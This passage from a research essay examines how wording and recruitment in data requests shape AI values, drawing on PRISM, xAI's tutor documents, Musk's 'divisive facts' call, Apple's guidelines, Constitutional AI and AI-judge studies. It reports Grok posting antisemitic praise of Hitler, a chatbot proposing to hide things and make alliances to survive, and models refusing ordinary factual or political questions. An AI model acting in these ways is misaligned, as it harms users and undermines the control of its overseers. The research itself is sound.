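The same people can express different values when asked for rules than when asked for rankings. PRISM's participants did something close to both. In the survey, they rated how important it was that a chatbot be factual, safe, creative and so on. After each conversation, they rated how much the same qualities had influenced their choice of model. The two sets of ratings correlated only weakly. People may not know what they want until they see it, or none of the replies may have raised a safety issue. Either way, a developer can't assume that a public vote on principles would predict which answers the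 public would choose.

Meta's Community Alignment dataset addresses a different weakness, which is that annotators usually choose between answers that are too alike. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), the paper that introduced the dataset, argues that this similarity keeps a model from learning some of the values people hold. Even a perfectly representative group of annotators can't choose an answer that nobody shows them. Bhatia and colleagues' finding that ordinary preference data hardly changed a model's stances has a similar explanation. OpenAI's three contrasting answers are one remedy. Meta's researchers want models to be able to represent different preferences before developers decide what to do about them, but they don't recommend that a chatbot adopt every preference they record.

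### Separating wording from recruitment

| Project | Request | Route | Main condition for taking part |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | Write and rank conversations | Unpaid, through online AI communities | Having heard of the project |
| PRISM | Talk to chatbots and score them | Paid, through Prolific | Fluent English |
| Collective Constitutional AI | Propose and vote on rules | Survey company | Familiarity with generative AI |
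| OpenAI | Rank answers to chosen prompts | Recruited in 19 countries | Ability to read English |

About 89% of the OpenAssistant survey's respondents were men, compared with 50.5% of PRISM's participants. PRISM's researchers used quotas to set the gender balance in advance in most countries, so this difference can't be attributed to PRISM's invitation, and PRISM's figures don't show whether men or women were more interested in the task. The difference in pay probably mattered too, as Groves's theory of survey requests would predict. The OpenAssistant website was open to anyone, but only people who had heard of it could take part.

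Language requirements can select for opinions as well. In Chile or Poland, fluent English speakers are probably younger, richer, better educated and more familiar with American politics than the general population. If such a group gave liberal answers to a request for "controversial" topics, the reason could be the wording or the language requirement. Statistical adjustment can't separate the two when everyone in the sample met the same requirement.

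The projects also lack a common measure of values, because OpenAssistant collected messages and rankings, PRISM collected scores, and Anthropic's project collected votes on rules. To compare two invitations fairly, researchers would need to use the same platform, pay and requirements for both, and give everyone who answered the same neutral task.

### Demographic balance and opinion

Three of these projects tried to make their contributors resemble a wider population in age, gender or other recorded traits. This corrects a skew in opinions only if, within each group, the people who respond think like those who don't, which is unlikely when the invitation is loaded.

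Balancing would fail badly in the first section's invented example, where holders of view E were ten times as likely as everyone else to answer the loaded call. Suppose there are as many men as women, and that 15% of men and 5% of women hold E.

| | Hold E in the population | Hold E among respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 15% | 64% |
| Women | 5% | 34% |
| Everyone, no adjustment | 10% | 53% |
| Everyone, men and women weighted equally | 10% | 49% |

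Men make up 62% of the respondents. Weighting the sexes equally corrects that imbalance completely, but it only lowers the share who hold E from 53% to 49%, and the true figure is 10%. Weighting by more categories would help only to the extent that they predict who holds E. The screening in Anthropic's project could have caused a similar problem. Its sample had the right proportion of older people, but included only those who had read or talked about generative AI.

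Kirk and colleagues tried to predict the topic of each PRISM conversation from the type of request and the participant's age, gender, region of birth, ethnicity and religion. Together these explained an average of 3% of the variation. This figure understates the importance of both the traits and the wording, because the measure is always low for rare topics. Abortion came up in 2% of conversations, and even if every one of them had followed the controversy request, the type of request would have explained only about 4% of the variation. A count of significant results is more informative. About 11% of the possible links between traits and topics were significant, compared with about 1% expected by chance. For example, older people asked more about elections, and Americans asked more about abortion than people in almost every other region.

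Individuals still differed a good deal in ways that these traits might not capture. When different people happened to score the same reply to the same prompt, the highest and lowest scores were 35 points apart on average. In the researchers' own check, one person's repeated scores were usually much closer together, though Ghafouri and colleagues found some large gaps. Only 40 replies, many of them greetings, were scored by more than one person, and some people may score more generously than others. But the result fits Maurer and colleagues' analysis of harmful-language ratings.

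A balanced sample is still useful for other reasons. Kirk and colleagues simulated small groups choosing one chatbot for everybody. The population tended to like the chosen model less when 100 American men chose than when 100 people from the balanced sample did. When 100 white Americans chose, the population as a whole was no worse off, but people who were not white were. A balanced group is less likely to overlook a minority's preferences, as long as the people representing the minority are typical of it.

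Adjusting a sample can also make it worse in other respects. To match the census more closely, Kirk and colleagues cut their American sample from 297 people to 230. They note that a smaller sample is less likely to be representative on traits they did not measure, and suggest that future projects also control for politics, education and income.

A developer worried about a particular opinion would do better to measure it directly. If contributors answered a standard survey question about immigration, for example, the developer could compare their answers with those of a national sample and reweight the data. In the invented example, giving holders of E a tenth of the total weight would bring support for answer A back to 36%. Reweighting would work only if the holders of E who responded judged the answers as other holders of E would, and only for opinions the developer had thought to ask about.

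## Press reports: politically loaded requests at xAI and Apple

The organisers of the projects in the previous section published their own requests. Outsiders know about politically loaded requests at AI companies mostly from leaked documents and, in one case, from a public post on X. In 2025 reporters described such requests at Apple and at xAI, which Elon Musk founded and which makes the chatbot Grok. They established fairly well what each company asked for, but found out much less about what contributors supplied and hardly anything about how it affected the models.

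### What xAI told its tutors

In February 2025 Business Insider reported on documents that xAI gave to its "AI tutors", the company's name for annotators. Futurism's *Fire in the Hole* puts the tutor team at about 1,500 workers and contractors, who earned $35 to $65 an hour. According to Snoswell's *How do you stop an AI model from turning Nazi?*, xAI told the tutors to look for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". Grok was not supposed to impose an opinion that confirmed or denied a user's bias, or to claim that both sides of a debate had merit when they did not.

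These rules leave the hardest decision to the tutor. If a user asks whether companies should set targets for hiring women, the tutor has to decide whether the question has two reasonable sides before applying either of the last two rules. A tutor watching for woke ideology will probably look harder at an answer that favours the targets than at one that opposes them.

Other outlets summarise the Business Insider report differently. In Musk Watch's version, xAI told tutors to be wary of woke ideology and cancel culture. Built In's *Everything You Need to Know About xAI, the Company Behind Grok* adds that reviewers had to challenge Grok's answers on feminism, socialism and other progressive topics. The verb matters because a tutor who is wary of a slogan may just mark down answers that repeat it, while one who challenges every answer about feminism creates many extra conversations on the subject.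 The training data would then contain far more criticism of feminism than of views tutors weren't told to challenge.

Tutors presumably read these onboarding documents after xAI had hired them, so the wording could change how they judged answers but not who had applied. However, Musk's opinions were well known, and later applicants may have seen the press coverage.

### A call for "divisive facts"

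Musk publicly criticized Grok in June 2025. When a reply to a user included the claim that right-wing violence in America "tends to be more deadly", which several studies support, he accused Grok of "parroting legacy media". After Grok drew on Media Matters, a progressive group that he was suing, he told the chatbot that its sourcing was terrible and that an update would follow that week.

On 21 June he asked X users to reply with "divisive facts" for training Grok, by which he meant statements that were politically incorrect but true. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025), an article for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, reports many false statements among the replies, including claims that second-hand smoke isn't real, that Michelle Obama is a man, and that Covid-19 vaccines caused millions of unexplained deaths.

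Czopek chose these examples because they were false, and the article doesn't give the number of replies or the share that were wrong. Musk's audience is so large that a reporter could probably find some wild claims in the replies to any appeal he made, even a politically neutral one. To measure the effect of the wording, a researcher would have to check a random sample of these replies and a random sample of replies to a neutral appeal to the same audience. The researcher would also have to separate out jokes and replies from Musk's critics, who might have had a different view of which facts were divisive.

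Musk also asked X users for difficult "galaxy brain" problems, which may allow a rough comparison, since both appeals went to much the same audience. If the accounts that answered one differed politically from those that answered the other, that would be some evidence of a selection effect, although people who enjoy hard puzzles may have unusual politics too.

Czopek's examples show that some contributors interpreted the request in a way Musk may not have intended, which fits Ghafouri and colleagues' warning that people can read the same criterion differently. The claim that second-hand smoke is not dangerous, for example, is "politically incorrect" only in the sense that health authorities reject it, since it offends no social group.

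### Why the wording attracts false claims

The call asked for claims that were both politically provocative and true. Contributors can tell without any research whether a claim will annoy their political opponents, but finding out whether it is true takes work, and people who already believe it see no need to check. The request therefore selects strongly for provocative claims, while the requirement that they be true does little unless somebody enforces it.

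Even honest and well-informed contributors will submit a disproportionate share of their false beliefs if they take "politically incorrect" to mean "rejected by mainstream sources", because mainstream sources are more likely to reject false beliefs than true ones. In an invented example, a person holds 1,000 beliefs, 900 of them true. Mainstream sources reject 80 of the 100 false beliefs and 45 of the 900 true ones. If this person sends xAI everything that mainstream sources reject, 80 of the 125 submissions (64%) will be false, although only 10% of the person's beliefs are false.

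The result depends on how often mainstream sources reject true claims, and Musk seems to think they do so a lot. If they rejected 180 of the 900 true beliefs instead of 45, the false share of the submissions would fall to 31%. That is still three times the person's usual error rate, but most of the submissions would now be true, and a developer might want them because other training data leaves them out. The argument also applies only to claims that mainstream sources deny. A request for truths that are merely rude to mention needn't bring in more errors than any other request.

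Readers' reactions probably made things worse. Someone scrolling through the replies can see which ones their own side will enjoy, and can like or repost them without knowing whether they are true. X's software also favors posts that are likely to get such reactions. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) examined the code that X has published for its main feed. In the 2025 version, a model makes 15 predictions about how likely a user is to like, repost or otherwise engage with a post, and the weighted sum of these predictions is the post's basic score. The code also includes optional filters for gore, adult content, spam and violence, but none of them checks whether a post is true.

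X keeps its ranking weights secret, so outsiders cannot tell how much a like counts relative to a reply. The 2023 code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two or four. X no longer uses that rule, but subscription status is still an input to the ranking model, with an unknown effect. Bekavac and Mayer audited the main feed, not the order of replies under a single post, so their results support the general point about rewards but do not show which replies to Musk's call became prominent. The rewards would affect training data only if xAI considered popularity when choosing replies, or if contributors copied popular replies. Such copying is plausible, since Parmar and colleagues found that workers imitate sample questions.

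A careful developer could remove most of the false replies by checking facts. Suppose 64% of the replies are false, and a reviewer throws out 90% of the false ones and mistakenly throws out 10% of the true ones. About one in six of the remaining replies would then be false. Checking facts would not correct the choice of topics, however. If most of the remaining replies were accurate statements about crimes by immigrants, a model trained on them would learn few falsehoods but might still bring up immigrant crime more readily than before.

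Snoswell notes that nobody outside xAI knows whether the company used the replies or how it checked them. xAI could have trained Grok to produce such claims, used them only as test questions, or ignored them. The first section's calculations on dilution suggest that even training on the replies might have had little effect, given the rest of Grok's training data.

### The antisemitic posts of July 2025

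Over the weekend of 4 July, xAI changed Grok's system prompt, the instructions a chatbot gets before every conversation. The new prompt instructed Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, "as long as they are well substantiated". Fortune (2025) reported that by the morning of 8 July, users were accusing Grok of a renewed tilt to the right. It had told one user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental", citing the conservative Heritage Foundation.

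That day Grok also posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI temporarily took it offline and deleted posts. The remarks came only 17 days after Musk's request for politically incorrect material, but the timing alone does not show that Grok learned antisemitism from the replies.

The available evidence points to a different cause. In a statement quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), xAI blamed an update to code that was "independent of the underlying language model" and ran for 16 hours. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports the company's explanation that outdated code had made Grok susceptible to existing posts on X, including extremist ones. xAI said it had found the cause through ablations, which means removing parts of the instructions to see whether the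 behaviour changes. Willison (2025) quotes the three lines that it identified:

- Grok tells it like it is and is "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- It should understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its answer.
- It should reply "just like a human" and keep the conversation engaging.

The second line may explain how the failure developed. Grok's antisemitic replies followed a post in which a troll account with a Jewish surname called children who died in a Texas flood "future fascists". A chatbot that has to match the tone of a thread will become more hostile as the thread does. Each hostile reply gives it more hostility to match, and the first line removes one reason for it to stop.

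Several other facts fit this explanation. The behaviour appeared suddenly, and xAI says it came from an update that was active for less than a day. A change in what a model has learned is harder to reverse, since the company has to retrain or replace the model. Grok also had a similar problem in May, when it began to mention "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about baseball and taxes. xAI attributed this to an unauthorised change to the prompt. Finally, Czopek places Musk's call in a discussion of Grok's next version, but the July posts came from Grok 3, which was already in use.

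xAI investigated its own product, though, and a coding mistake is less embarrassing than a badly trained model. Nor do the ablations rule out a contribution from training. They show that this particular model behaved badly with the three lines and not without them. A model with different training might have followed the same lines and been merely rude. Grok learns partly from posts on X, which could have made it readier to produce antisemitic jokes whether or not xAI ever used the replies to Musk.

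Outside observers also blamed a different line of the prompt than xAI did. Snoswell considered the published instruction about politically incorrect claims a likely key factor, and xAI removed it. But the company restored a prompt that allowed politically incorrect answers on 15 July, which it probably would not have done if it believed the removed instruction was the main cause.

Independent data partly supports xAI's account of tone. For *@GROKSET*, Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) collected about 1.1 million posts from X conversations involving Grok between March and October 2025. Software flagged 366 of Grok's replies (0.09%) as toxic. Three annotators read the flagged replies and found two recurring causes: users had asked Grok to play a character, or Grok had copied a user's abusive style.

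The 0.09% figure can't show how serious the July failure was. The software recorded no identity attacks during a period when Grok had publicly praised Hitler. Migliarini and colleagues warn that X may have removed the worst posts before they could collect them, and they call their figure a lower bound. They also sampled only about 150 conversations for every six hours of July, so the 16 hours of the failure would have supplied about 400 of the nearly 183,000 conversations.

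The July posts are evidence of how a loaded phrase in a system prompt affects a model that is already trained. They don't show how a solicitation affects training, because xAI wasn't asking for training data when it wrote the prompt. The posts could have affected training indirectly if xAI later trained Grok on X posts that included Grok's own, but Musk has said the company removes AI-written text from its data.

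### Testing Grok under its old instructions

The New York Times measured the effect of the system prompts more systematically. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, the reporters took 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. They put the questions to Grok through xAI's API, each time adding one of xAI's past system prompts.

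One question was whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Under the 16 May prompt, Grok said it couldn't answer "without neutral statistics". Under the 6 July prompt, it said the data associated the left with more violent incidents. By 11 July, more than half of the 41 answers had moved to the right, especially those about government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the Times passage quoted by FlowingData.

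If 21 answers moved right and 14 moved left, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about three times in ten, assuming each answer was equally likely to move either way. The actual split may have been wider, and the division by subject makes pure chance a less likely explanation. Still, a company that wanted a chatbot to be more conservative on everything got one that was more conservative on taxes and more liberal on abortion. An instruction to be "politically incorrect" doesn't specify a position on either, so how the model interprets it depends on what it learned in training.

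The changes were also erratic. heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"* reports that the first update after the antisemitic posts moved the answers sharply to the left, and that xAI reversed this within days. eWeek's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers* reports that one of Grok's answers changed overnight to name low birth rates, a favourite subject of Musk's, as the greatest risk. Changes this quick are typical of edits to a model's instructions.

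The reporters recreated the old behaviour by changing the system prompt, so new training data can't explain the differences they found. A further test used the version of Grok that xAI sells to businesses, which doesn't have these editorial instructions. Its answers to the same questions were much more neutral, similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. If the June replies had already pushed the underlying model far to the right, this version's answers should have shown it. The test can't detect a small shift, a shift on subjects outside the 41 questions, or the effects of later training.

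### Apple's revised guidelines

The Apple case is closer to ordinary data work. In September 2025 Politico reported on two sets of guidelines for about 200 annotators in Barcelona who worked for Apple through the subcontractor Transperfect. They used the first set between 2024 and early 2025. Apple issued the second in March 2025, two months after Donald Trump returned to the presidency. The table combines the changes listed by AppleInsider and in 9to5Mac's *Apple denies Politico report on AI guideline changes*.

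| Subject | Earlier guidelines | March 2025 guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Intolerance | A section defining it | A note that discrimination is harmful |
| Systemic racism | Mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Sensitive topics | LGBTQ+ rights, gun control, disputed territories in general | Also diversity policies, vaccines, elections, Gaza, Crimea, Kashmir and Taiwan |
| "Radical" as a political label | Discriminatory | Inflammatory |
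| Mentions of Trump | 3 | 11 |

Apple said that claims of a shift in its approach or policy were "completely false" and that it updates its list of topics regularly. Transperfect's co-chief executive also called the claims completely false, saying that his company had received more than 70 updates in a year and that none had changed any policy. Neither company denied the particular changes, so the dispute is mostly about whether new wording in a guideline amounts to a new policy.

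The timing is weaker evidence of political motives than it seems, because Transperfect received more than 70 updates a year, or about one every five days, so some update would have closely followed any political event. Politico's reporters also found that the guidelines had become more detailed but had not changed how the model should ultimately behave towards Trump. The content of the changes is harder to dismiss as coincidence, because the new administration had begun targeting diversity policies. But MobileSyrup (2025) goes beyond the evidence when it describes Apple as updating its models to react better to the Trump presidency, because the leaked documents contain instructions to annotators and no measurements of a model.

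According to AppleInsider, when a topic is marked as controversial, annotators are meant to pay close attention to it and expect more consideration, context and evidence in the answer. This would probably favour better answers to a question about a disputed territory. If the question is whether vaccines cause autism, an annotator could reward an answer that gives more evidence that they don't, or one that treats the matter as unsettled. Rewarding the latter would encourage the kind of hedging that Ouyang and colleagues saw in InstructGPT. Whether anything similar happened at Apple depends on the examples in the guidelines and how annotators used them.

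Removing the section on intolerance could also have increased the influence of the annotators' own opinions. "Systemic racism" is a loaded term because it carries a theory of society that many conservatives reject. "Discrimination is harmful" is also a value judgment, but most people agree with it. Given Röttger and colleagues' results on short definitions, replacing a defined category with a general note might make the guideline less partisan but the labels less consistent.

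Selection played a smaller part here than in Musk's call. The annotators were already employed, and they weren't supposed to know that their client was Apple, although AppleInsider says there were enough signs to guess. Any change in their labels would have been mainly a response effect. Apple could easily measure it by having the annotators rate a set of old answers again under the new guidelines. Outsiders can't run that test, and comparing Apple's products before and after the new guidelines would mix their effect with that of dozens of other changes. Some of those changes concerned nonpolitical criteria. Search Engine Land's *Apple's Preference Ranking Guidelines* describes another leaked Apple manual, 170 pages long and dated 27 January, under which reviewers scored answers on qualities such as truthfulness, harmfulness and user satisfaction.

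### Loaded instructions as a correction

Defenders of such instructions argue that the models were already slanted. The New York Times noted that most major chatbots lean left in studies using political questions. Researchers attribute this partly to training data with a global perspective and partly to feedback that rewards "kind and fair" answers. Even selecting data only for truthfulness may give a model a political lean, as a later section discusses. Wynne, in *Regarding Apple's AI guidelines shift*, argues that well-meant attempts to prevent harm can build particular political views into a model, and sees Apple's changes as a correction.

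The argument is stronger than xAI's critics tend to acknowledge, because an instruction that names only one side's faults can produce a balanced result. In an invented example, 25 of every 100 answers a model gives are slanted, 20 to the left and 5 to the right. Tutors looking for left-wing slant correct 80% of the left-leaning answers but only 20% of the right-leaning ones, which leaves four of each.

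If a model gave ten left-leaning and ten right-leaning answers, the same instruction would leave two that lean left and eight that lean right, even though every correction was justified. A developer who uses a one-sided instruction to correct a model therefore has to measure the slant first and withdraw the instruction once the slant is gone. The public accounts of xAI's tutor documents don't mention any such measurement.

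The example also depends on tutors being able to recognise a slanted answer. Musk complained about Grok's statement on right-wing political violence, though several studies supported it. If tutors follow the same standard, they will replace some accurate answers with answers that please the other side. The evidence that chatbots lean left has a similar weakness, because researchers have to define the centre before they can measure distance from it. The midpoint of American opinion is a reasonable centre for a question about tax rates, but the midpoint between people who believe vaccines killed millions and people who don't would be a false answer.

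Some developers try to avoid the problem by writing instructions with a standard that applies to every side. Fortune (2025) reported in November that Anthropic had rewritten Claude's system prompt so that the model would avoid unsolicited political opinions, use neutral terms and pass the "Ideological Turing Test". A model passes this test if it can explain a view well enough that people who hold it would accept the explanation as their own. An annotator could apply the test to answers on either side of the abortion debate. But the test is much better suited to describing opinions than to settling facts, and someone still has to decide which terms are neutral.

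The US government adopted its own loaded criterion in July 2025, when Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that allows agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the dogmas a model must not favour, so it defines neutrality by one side's fault, much as xAI's tutor documents did. It came after both those documents and Apple's March guidelines, so it can't have prompted either. It applies to federal purchases rather than consumer chatbots, but a company that sells the same model to both markets has a reason to satisfy it in both. Vendors can meet its transparency requirement by disclosing system prompts, specifications or evaluations, presumably without disclosing their instructions to annotators.

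## Experiments with AI systems as the suppliers of data

Apple's annotators in Barcelona worked from a written guideline. When an AI system does the same job, the solicitation is a prompt. According to *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), AI systems now score model outputs for preference learning in commercial use and write most of the example answers.

Nobody volunteers to answer a prompt, so its wording can't change who answers. The first section's formula, which adds up the contributions of many people, shrinks to a single term:

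share of y under w ∝ P(y | m, w) × P(y is kept | w)

Here m is the model the developer chose. The response and filtering effects remain. The selection effect disappears, but the choice of m has a similar result because the leanings of one model replace the opinions of a pool of contributors.

### From a written principle to a preference label

Constitutional AI, which Bai and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses AI judgments of harmlessness instead of human ones. The researchers took a model trained only to be helpful and gave it 182,831 prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. People had written just under a quarter of these, and a model had written the rest. The helpful model answered each prompt, criticised its answer using a principle drawn at random from a list of 16, and rewrote the answer. It did this four times per prompt, and the researchers fine-tuned a new model on the rewritten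 answers.

The new model then wrote two answers to each prompt. A separate *feedback model* received the conversation, one randomly drawn principle and the two answers, labelled A and B, and completed the line "The answer is". One principle asked for the answer more likely to come from "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person". The researchers recorded the probability that the feedback model assigned to each letter, so a typical label might be 62% for A and 38% for B. They trained a reward model on these labels and 135,296 human comparisons on helpfulness, and the rest of the process was ordinary RLHF.

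When an AI system supplies the data, a figure of 62% reflects one model's uncertainty rather than the disagreement among people it reflects in human data, but the reward model treats the two alike.

The labels also depend on the wording of the prompt. When the researchers told the feedback model to reason step by step before choosing, its probabilities moved close to 0 or 1, and chatbots trained on these labels gave more extreme replies. The researchers therefore limited these labels to between 40% and 60%. By the first section's formula, a label of 99% implies a reward gap of 4.6, and a label of 60% implies a gap of 0.41. An instruction that mentions no values can thus make a preference about ten times stronger, and a developer can undo this by limiting the range of the labels.

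The feedback model received one principle at a time, so any compromise between principles came from averaging over many labels. A human annotator, by contrast, can read a whole guideline and weigh one rule against another.

### One general principle or a list of specific ones

*Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023) tested how detailed a feedback model's principles need to be. The specific set had four principles for each of five things a chatbot might say: that it wants power, wants to survive, wants to copy itself, likes risk, or has a right to define its own identity. The general alternative was to do what is best for humanity, phrased nine ways. In the cleanest comparison, the feedback model judged the same pairs of answers under both sets, so only the principles differed.

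The reward model trained on the specific list was slightly better at recognising the behaviours on that list. The one trained on the general principle did nearly as well on several of them but poorly on self-identity, where it scored the intended answer higher only about 60% of the time. Kundu and colleagues suggest that self-identity is less closely connected to the good of humanity.

The general principle did better than the specific list on ordinary harm, such as offensive language or advice on breaking the law. The test used 500 pairs of answers on which four crowdworkers had agreed. Another reward model, trained under the general principle on a wider range of questions, beat one trained on human judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness. The specific list carried over to some traits it didn't mention, such as narcissism, but the general principle covered more of the problems the researchers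 had not anticipated.

The general principle was less general than its name suggests, because three of its nine phrasings contrasted the good of humanity with the AI's own interests or desires. That contrast makes the expected answer to a question about power or survival nearly obvious. The researchers chose the phrasings somewhat arbitrarily and did not test others. The principle also worked well only with the largest of five reward models, which had 175 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). Current models are much more capable, so this limit probably matters less now.

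Kundu and colleagues then trained chatbots with these reward models. When both were also trained on the same human helpfulness data, a chatbot trained on the general principle was about as helpful as one trained on an ordinary constitution, and nearly as harmless. It was also much less likely to express a desire for power or survival. When asked how it would protect something essential to its survival, the chatbot trained on the ordinary constitution typically suggested hiding the thing and making alliances. The one trained on the general principle replied that it would not deceive or harm anyone just to survive.

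That difference may come from the choice of questions as well as the choice of principles. The general-principle data came from nearly 98,000 questions about traits of this kind, whereas the ordinary constitution's data came from prompts meant to provoke offensive or illegal content.

The general principle also had side effects. Without human data on helpfulness, the chatbot became evasive as training went on. With or without that data, it declined to express views on politics, religion and ethics. When asked whether it would say its country should welcome immigrants, it answered that an AI system should not give an opinion. None of the nine phrasings mentions politics. The phrasings about the AI's own interests may have taught the models that an AI should have no preferences, but the researchers did not test this.

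They see a larger problem in leaving the meaning of "best for humanity" to an AI system, because its interpretation will depend on culture, language and era. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* adds that any resulting bias is hard to detect before the developer releases the model. Röttger and colleagues' human annotators also relied on their own opinions, but those opinions differed and partly cancelled out, whereas a single feedback model applies the same bias to every label.

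### Where a model's leanings come from

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) measured such leanings in ten leading reward models, each built on either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. Each model scored every word in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In earlier work, a Gemma-based model had given its highest scores to versions of "Love" and a Llama-based model to versions of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

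The ten models showed the same pattern. Those built on Llama ranked words about achievement and independence higher, while those built on Gemma ranked words about relationships higher. The gaps were about 0.4 standard deviations, similar to the smallest personality gaps between volunteers for the prison study and volunteers for the plain study.

To test whether training removes this difference, the researchers trained their own reward models on identical data. The gap shrank early in training and then stopped shrinking. Training on roughly 100,000 comparisons or more removed most of the difference between Llama and Gemma, but not the difference between either of them and Qwen, a Chinese model. One-word answers are a crude measure of values, and the experiment tested reward models rather than feedback models. But a feedback model starts from the same kind of pretraining, so it probably has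 similar leanings. If it also supplies the labels, more data would reinforce those leanings instead of correcting them.

### The public's constitution and the company's

The clearest test of how written principles affect a finished chatbot comes from the project in which about 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on rules. Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's. Both models had the same pretraining, human helpfulness data, prompts, number of training steps and random seeds, so only the constitutions differed. The table gives helpfulness and harmlessness as Elo scores relative to an existing Anthropic model.

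| Test | Public's constitution | Company's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness | 6 ± 9 | 8 ± 9 |
| Harmlessness | 0 ± 9 | 22 ± 9 |

The public's rules had no measurable cost in capability or helpfulness. Raters found the company's model slightly more harmless, but a lead of 22 points means winning only about 53% of comparisons, and the difference was barely significant. (The paper calls this score "harmlessness" in one place and "harmfulness" in another, so even its direction is a little uncertain.)

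The difference was clearer on a test of social bias, which checks whether a model relies on a stereotype when a question can't be answered from the information given. The public's model was less biased in all nine categories, including race, gender and religion. The improvement was comparatively large for disability, which Huang and colleagues connect to the public's rule about accessibility. That is plausible, but about half of the ideas in the two constitutions differed, so the experiment can't show which rule was responsible. With one model per constitution, it also can't show how much the scores would vary between training runs.

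The researchers compared the models' answers to political survey questions with those of Americans from very conservative to very liberal. Neither constitution moved the model towards one side relative to the other. The public's model resembled every group less, by 2 to 3 percentage points, apparently because it declined to give an opinion more often. The public had asked for impartiality, and the model seems to have learned to avoid taking political positions, much as Kundu and colleagues' models did.

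The public's model was more forthcoming about facts. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the company's model refused to answer. When asked whether murder should be legal, the public's model argued against it, and the company's model declined to discuss it. The researchers wrote these prompts to bring out differences, so the results don't show how often ordinary users would notice one.

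The public's rules might have had a larger effect with other prompts. Both models trained on the same set of harmful prompts, and Huang and colleagues think prompts suited to each constitution might have worked better. A rule about disabled users can't have much influence if hardly any of the training conversations involve them.

### Telling a model what to do or what to avoid

The public's rules were mostly about what a chatbot should do, while the company's were more about what it should avoid. In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested whether this difference matters. They had a small Llama model choose between two answers in 1,800 conversations under each of 185 principles, and compared its choices with people's. The model agreed with people 57.8% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%.

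The odds of agreement with people were 27% higher under positive principles, such as choosing the most reliable answer, than under negative ones. The researchers say that matching people was 27% more likely, which overstates the difference, since it is roughly six percentage points at this level of agreement. They also classified existing principles as positive or negative instead of writing each one both ways, so the two groups may have covered different subjects.

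Training reversed the pattern. The researchers fine-tuned a model on 58 of Anthropic's principles, and an AI judge compared its answers with the original model's under each principle. The trained model won 63% of comparisons under a principle against aggression, but only 25% under one that put humanity first. It averaged 45.5% across all 58, so it followed the principles slightly less well than the original model did. Kyrychenko and colleagues suggest that models follow clear prohibitions more easily than abstract aims. The training conversations may also have contributed, because they came from Anthropic's red-team data and could have taught caution whatever the principle. A principle that produces labels people agree with will not necessarily produce a chatbot that follows it.

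### How far AI labels change with the prompt

The best comparison between AI and human annotators uses the 3,000 tweets that Kern and colleagues' annotators labelled in five layouts. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) had seven models label the same tweets for offensive language and hate speech. The 12 versions of the task used the same definitions but varied whether the model judged the two categories together or separately, whether it saw tweets singly or in batches of six, and whether it had to state its confidence.

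When a model repeated the same version three times, its labels were nearly the same each time (median kappa of 0.91). Agreement fell to 0.76 across versions. The share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%, depending on the model and the version. Much of this range came from the choice of model. GPT-4o-mini labelled 39.8% of the tweets as hate speech on average, while GPT-5.4 labelled 18.6%.

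Reiter and colleagues estimate that changing the version moved the labelled share by a standard deviation of about 5.6 percentage points. Among Kern and colleagues' human annotators, the corresponding figures were 3.3 points for offensive language and 2.7 for hate speech. The models therefore look about twice as sensitive as people, but the human annotators weren't asked to label tweets in batches of six or state their confidence, and those changes might have affected them too. Batching alone reduced the share of tweets the models labelled offensive by 5.9 points on average. For hate speech, it led three models to give more labels and four to give fewer, so a developer can't correct for it without testing the particular model.

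Changing the definition has similarly uneven effects. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher, 2025) tested three models with definitions built from interchangeable parts, such as a list of protected traits or a warning that hate can be implicit. More detail sometimes helped a model catch more hate speech and sometimes reduced false positives, but the effect varied between models and datasets.

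An AI judge's labels should change when the meaning of its *rubric*, the written criteria for scoring, changes, and stay the same otherwise. Current judges do neither reliably. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) compared three equivalent versions of a rubric, including one with the criteria in reverse order and one reworded. Methods that relied directly on the rubric's text tended to give different scores for different versions. A method that first converted the rubric into a fixed scoring specification gave more consistent scores.

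*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) altered rubrics in ways that should have changed the verdict. One judge changed its verdict as intended in only 16.8% of cases and another in 32.2%. The judges gave negative verdicts much more often when rubrics contained words such as "fail" and "not", which suggests that they relied partly on the rubric's tone. A loaded criterion might therefore affect AI labels through its tone as well as its meaning.

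*Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying a rubric increased agreement among AI judges, as detailed guidelines did among Röttger and colleagues' annotators, but did not increase the judges' agreement with people. High agreement among AI judges is therefore weak evidence that a rubric expresses what its author meant.

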